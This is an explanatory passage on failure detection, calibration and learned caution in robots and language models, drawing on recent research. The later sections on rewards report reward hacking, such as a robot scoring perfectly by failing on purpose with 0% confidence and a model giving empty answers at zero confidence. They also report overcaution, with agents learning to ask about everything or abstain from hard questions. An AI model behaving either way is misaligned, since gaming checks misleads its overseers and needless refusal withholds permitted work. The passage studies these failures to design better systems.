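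Some high scores are artefacts of run length. Many simulators stop a run as soon as it succeeds but let failures continue to the time limit, so a detector could get a perfect score just by measuring how long each run lasts. SAFE's researchers corrected for this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two signals reached an AUROC of 1.000 without such a correction.

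### How much warning, and what to do with it

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the damage. For one model in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step. But when *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested the same detector on new tasks with another model, the alarms came on average 27% of the run's length after the failure had begun. SAFE's human annotators often marked the start of a failure only once the arm had been stuck for a few seconds, which makes an alarm look earlier, while the later paper used a language model to mark the start.

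Methods that warn earlier are often less accurate. In the comparison in *ReAP* (2026), one version of SAFE gave the earliest warnings for one robot model but missed many failures, while another method, FIPER, had higher balanced accuracy but raised its alarms late. The time available for a warning also depends on the kind of failure. In one set of simulated tasks in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), robots that went for the wrong object failed after about 7 seconds on average, and those that misplaced an object failed after about 15 seconds.

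The response to an alarm can do harm too. *MOON* (2026) studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. In 1,839 trips, its monitor raised an alarm on 375 of the 666 trips that would have failed and on 152 of the 1,173 that would have succeeded. Half of the alarms came at least 13 steps after the robot left the right path. The recovery routine then saved about 164 of the trips that would have failed but ruined about 68 that would have succeeded, for a net gain of 96. A simpler response to the same alarms would have produced a net gain of only about 33. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore recommends judging a monitor together with the action it triggers.

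Another way to reduce the harm is to ignore harmless surprises. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to flag anything unusual, then a vision-language model to discard alarms about changes that don't threaten the task.

### When the new cases are different

All the fixed thresholds above are reliable only if new cases resemble those used to set them. MOON allowed false alarms on 10% of good trips but got 13%, because it calibrated its monitor in the training buildings and tested it in new ones. SAFE, which calibrated on one group of tasks and tested on another, had more false alarms than its setting allowed in three of five test sets.

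In a more extreme case from FAIL-Detect, some versions of the detector flagged almost every run as a failure, including the successes, when Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel beforehand or replaced it with one of a new colour. Setting new thresholds for each situation helped, but the robot first had to succeed there several times. In some of these tests, the margin was based on only 12 to 18 successful runs, fewer than the 19 needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the highest score can guarantee no better than one false alarm in 13 successful runs.

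Old thresholds can become wrong even for a robot that stays in one place. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that worn parts, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate a robot can all cause this. A robot's successive moments of operation also resemble each other, so they aren't exchangeable even if nothing changes.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how engineers can widen the margin to allow for a limited shift in conditions. In the simplest case, if no kind of situation becomes more than twice as common as during calibration, the error rate can at most double, so a robot calibrated for 5% will stay below 10%. This gives no protection against a situation that never occurred before, such as the first snow, because any increase from zero is more than a doubling.

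The robot can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* considers robots that update their safety margins from past errors. New margins change how the robots move, which changes their later errors, so the old guarantee may no longer apply. The paper's method estimates how much an update could change those errors and adds that amount to the margin.

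## Why can learned doubt stay wrong?

A delivery robot finds out whether it can cross a road only by trying. If it waits or asks a person instead, its record for that road stays the same, so its doubt does too. Researchers call this problem *one-sided feedback*, or *selective labels*. Banks have it too, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan.

### Timidity that preserves itself

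Suppose a robot has tried a crossing ten times and succeeded eight times. It uses its success rate, 80%, as its confidence, and its threshold is 95%, so from now on it asks. Suppose also that the two failures were bad luck and its true success rate is 99%. If a question counts as a loss of 1 and a failure as a loss of 20, as before, asking loses 0.8 more on average than trying the crossing. Thirty successes in a row would bring the robot's record to 38 out of 40, which is 95%, but it no longer tries the crossing, so its confidence stays at 80%.

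If the robot crosses anyway on a random 5% of occasions, it needs about 600 occasions to make 30 attempts. One more failure during these attempts raises the requirement to 57 successes out of 60, which takes 50 attempts, or about 1,000 occasions. On average, a robot with a true success rate of 99% needs 750 occasions, and one with a rate of 96% needs 3,000.

Now suppose the robot has succeeded 98 times out of 100 at a crossing where its true rate is only 90%. It keeps crossing, fails about once in ten attempts, and after about 70 more crossings its record drops below 95%. The robot does correct its estimate, but this takes about seven more failures, any of which could be serious.

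Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones as well. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, and the option's true average payoff is zero. If the two payoffs average above zero, the learner samples ten more times; otherwise, it samples once more. On average, an initial estimate of 1 shrinks to about 0.17, while an initial estimate of −1 shrinks to −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final estimate is 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

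Allowing for sample size removes only part of the problem. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners, who do this, are unbiased on average, but that most still end up too pessimistic if they sample more after a good start. If each robot in a fleet learned alone, most would therefore be too timid. Sharing records would help, because one robot's unlucky start would then count for less.

More data about other kinds of case may not help either. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) considers a learner that updates only on the cases it accepts. In one example, a tenth of the cases are of a kind that shares no features with the rest. If the true value of that kind is just above the cut-off for acceptance, noise may put the learner's first estimate below the cut-off. The learner then rejects every later case of that kind, and its losses grow for as long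 as it runs.

Their remedy is to accept a case if the estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty exceeds the cut-off. In a simple version for the robot, eight successes out of ten have a standard error of about 13 points. Adding two standard errors to 80% puts the total above the 95% cut-off, so the robot tries again. With 80 successes out of 100, the standard error is 4 points and the total is 88%, so it keeps asking. This is the opposite of the pessimism in an earlier section, which subtracts uncertainty from the predicted reward. A bank can risk a bad loan to gain information, but a robot can't risk hitting a cyclist for the same reason.

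Giving up permanently can also be the right decision. Wei (2020) showed in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept cases until the evidence falls below a threshold and then stop. Even this policy will sometimes abandon a good crossing, because the benefit of discovering that it is good would come too late to justify risking more failures.

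The way software records untried options also matters. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a program that judges which ground a robot can cross. One version learned that the strip a vehicle had driven over was passable, and took its examples of impassable ground from outside that strip. Using this version on a route of about 1.1 km through forest and gravel, a wheeled robot drove itself 87.5% of the way, and its operator took over eight times. Another version extended the "passable" label to the whole surface around the strip and left most other untested ground unlabelled. With that version, the robot drove itself 99.0% of the way with three takeovers, better than with a version trained on human labels (96.3% and seven). The test covered one route on one day, but the principle applies to crossings too, so a robot should record a crossing it has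 refused as unknown, not as a failure.

### What it costs to find out

Random trials give an unbiased answer, but failed trials have real consequences. If the robot's true success rate at the crossing is 80%, the average penalty is 4 per trial, compared with 1 for asking a question, so 30 trials add 90 to the total penalty. That might be acceptable when failure only means stuck wheels. On the road, where one failure is as bad as 10,000 questions, even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would incur an average penalty of 100 per trial. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running DreamLedger's random audits in simulation, where they confirmed that refused predictions failed more often.

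A safer trial might take place early on a Sunday, with a person ready to stop the robot. But this takes up the person's time, and 30 successes on an empty road are weak evidence of how the robot will do among lorries on Monday.

In *shadow operation*, the robot's software runs while someone else drives, and records what it would have done. Bonilla and colleagues ran a rival program this way on 24 recorded drives. The robot takes no risk, but engineers see only the outcomes of the driver's choices. If the driver waits, they can check whether the gap in traffic was long enough for the robot, but only by assuming that no other driver would have reacted to the robot. People also adapt to what a robot usually does, so drivers may stop making way for one that always waits. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings where people react to a decision rule and the outcomes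 of rejected cases stay hidden.

Simulation can provide thousands of crossings overnight, but if the simulator leaves out wet paint, those crossings won't correct a robot that knows nothing about it. A smaller number of real outcomes can correct some of the simulator's errors. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained a failure detector in simulation and set its thresholds with real runs, which gave better results than using real runs alone.

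### Failures too rare to count

Accidents correct overconfidence only if there are enough of them. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 crossings without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, so we can't conclude that the rate is lower. A robot that fails on average once in 200 crossings would complete 300 without a failure 22% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failure-free crossings. The 99.99% threshold for the road full of lorries requires about 30,000, or 47,000 if the robot fails once. At 100 crossings a day, 30,000 would take 300 days.

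A Bayesian estimate can combine the data with what engineers already believe. But if the failure has never happened, the result depends heavily on that prior belief, and engineers can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for an event nobody has seen. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs much less from them, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours. Many distributions fit this statement. The method updates all of them on the failure-free hours so far, using the probability *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> of seeing no failure in *t* hours at a rate of λ, and reports the lowest and highest resulting estimates.

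With that one statement, the highest estimate of the failure rate is one in about 2,000 hours after 100 hours without a failure, one in 7,200 after 1,000, and one in 9,600 after 10,000. It never falls below one in 10,000, however long the robot runs without a failure, because the statement also fits a belief that the rate is almost exactly that. To justify a lower estimate, engineers would have to say more about how low the rate might be and support it with other evidence.

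For failures that happen regularly, the method averages the prior rate and the observed rate, weighting each by its hours of observation. If a prior rate of 0.1 failures an hour counts as much as ten hours of observation, and the robot then fails five times in ten hours, the estimate is (10 × 0.1 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.3 failures an hour. Engineers can give ranges for the prior rate and its weight, which produce a range for the estimate.

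Zhao and colleagues tested both parts on a simulated underwater robot that inspected six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleaned the overgrown ones with a water jet. A failed cleaning was a regular event, while catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot was one engineers hoped never to see. Before each attempt, the robot checked its possible plans for the remaining chains. It rejected any that carried more than a 5% risk of catastrophic damage or needed too much energy, then chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, where the robot succeeded on its third attempt, all eight plans passed at first. Seven passed after the first failure and five after the second, because each failure used energy and made cleaning look less reliable.

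The 5% limit applies to a single mission, so a fleet could meet it and still average one catastrophe every 20 missions. The method also relies on the engineers' list of what can happen. If they leave out a kind of damage, the robot doesn't estimate a rate for it.

### When the record goes out of date

A robot that needs 300 days to collect its clean crossings will work through several seasons and probably several software updates. If engineers keep the whole record, much of it describes conditions that no longer apply. If they keep only the last 100 crossings, the limit of 3/*n* never falls below 3%. Waymo's feature for making way for buses had a good record until an update changed the predictions it received. One robot's record may also not suit another. Bonilla and colleagues note that a heavy robot that can flatten brush will label it passable, which is wrong for a smaller robot.

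Alarm thresholds can do badly on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, an ordinary conformal threshold kept false alarms within their target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Some runs are expected to exceed the target even on familiar tasks, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average. The paper's own method sets targets for both false alarms and timely detection. If the data can't support both, it returns no threshold, which is better than giving an engineer one that only appears to work. On new tasks, the method met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs where it returned a threshold. But it returned none in four to seven of the 14 runs, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest ones.

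Engineers can also try to prepare a detector for a shift. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to a detector's training and calibration data. The detector then separated failures from successes better in all four combinations of robot model and setting. With one model on a real arm, its F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that a detector would have scored by labeling every attempt a failure.

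A new correction fitted to old data is unlikely to help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on satellite images, a correction fitted to clean images barely changed one model's ECE under cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. A different kind of model, a Gaussian process, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, so the choice of model can matter more than a later correction.

### How rewards distort doubt

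If a robot learns by reinforcement learning when to ask, its threshold comes from the reward. Suppose it receives 1 for a success, 0 for asking and −λ for a failure. Compared with a success, asking then costs 1 and a failure costs 1 + λ, so by the earlier threshold rule the best policy acts when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this reward for language models that may decline to answer. A λ of 1 gives a confidence threshold of 50%, and a λ of 19 gives 95%. If designers penalise failures but reward nothing, asking is never worse than acting, so the robot learns to ask about everything. If they penalise only requests, it learns to guess.

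A more detailed reward can still imply a strange threshold. *PACT* (2026), a system for household robots, gives 1 for correctly staying silent, 1 − *c* for a necessary question, −*c* for an unnecessary one, and −1 for failing to ask when necessary. If *p* is the probability that no question is needed, silence is worth 2*p* − 1 and asking is worth 1 − *p* − *c*. The robot should therefore ask only when

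$$p < \frac{2-c}{3}$$

Even if asking a question carries no penalty (*c* = 0), the robot stays silent whenever it is more than 67% sure, because an unnecessary question loses the reward for staying silent. That threshold may be fine for choosing between two mugs, but not for putting a metal bowl in a microwave. In the microwave case, the designers' reward would not match what the owner cares about, however well the robot learned from it.

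A robot may also never discover that asking questions is useful. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to fetch an object after an ambiguous request, such as a request for a cup when there were several.

| What the training rewarded | Success rate | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
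| Success only | 0% | 0 |
| Steps towards success | 34.9% | 3.8 times |
| Success, steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 times |

With the first reward, the robot would have earned nothing until it found a long sequence of correct actions and questions by chance. The third reward needed another language model, with full information about the simulated home, to judge which questions were useful. Those judgments would be harder to get in a real home.

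One-sided feedback can also occur during training. A common method for training language models compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If the model declines every time, all the attempts get the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem, which earlier researchers had seen in practice and called an "abstention trap". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that a model rewarded for declining may stop attempting hard questions, which would keep both its answers and its confidence from improving.

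Rewarding only good calibration doesn't solve this. The Brier score favours true probabilities for a given set of actions, but a learner that also chooses its actions can pick ones whose results are easy to predict. A delivery robot could get a perfect score by driving into the kerb every time and reporting 0% confidence of success. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that a language model trained this way soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero.

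Rewarding both correctness and calibration works better than rewarding only one. In one comparison in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers was right 44% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.457. A model rewarded only with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.009 but was right less than 1% of the time. With a reward that combined correctness and a logarithmic score, the model was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.061. These results are for language models answering questions, whose mistakes during training do less harm than a robot's.

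### Would a fixed rule be safer?

An engineer might prefer a fixed, conservative rule, such as never crossing beside a hedge or never pushing harder than 50 newtons. Engineers can check such a rule in advance, and neither luck nor a badly chosen reward will change it. Learned doubt, by contrast, can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that create several candidate movements by adding random noise to one, then carry out the most promising. Disagreement among the candidates, which might seem a natural measure of doubt, had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise but practically none with whether the movement broke a safety limit.

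The same experiments show how a fixed rule can fail. With a limit of 50 newtons for every object, 45% of movements counted as unsafe. Even expert demonstrations exceeded the limit in 92% of attempts with the butter. Singh and colleagues then set a separate limit for each object, based on the force that experts used, and the share of unsafe movements fell to 8.6%. But the new limit for butter was 260 newtons, which does not reflect how much force a person's fingers can withstand. If the original limit was there to protect people, the engineers should keep it and accept that the robot will fail with the butter.

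Fixed rules also go out of date. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when it had few cars, and Uber chose its one-second delay on the assumption that the operator would be watching. Neither rule could adjust when those conditions didn't hold.

The choice between learned doubt and a fixed rule depends largely on how many outcomes a robot can safely collect. In the service lane, where the threshold is 50% and a failure means a stuck wheel, a few dozen attempts are enough and random trials do little harm, so learned doubt should soon do better than a fixed rule. On the road full of lorries, the robot can't safely make 30,000 attempts to find out whether it is good enough, so people have to set the limit using other evidence, such as braking tests and measurements of sensor range.

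A robot can combine learned doubt with fixed rules. In Li and colleagues' system, low credit can make a drone look again, but however high its credit, fixed rules keep the drone out of space that its model predicts is occupied or doesn't cover. This limits the harm from overconfidence, but the rules may still be too strict. If a rule stops a robot from ever crossing beside a hedge, the robot can't gather evidence against that rule, so its engineers have to schedule tests, for example by supervising a few crossings at a quiet hour after each major software update.
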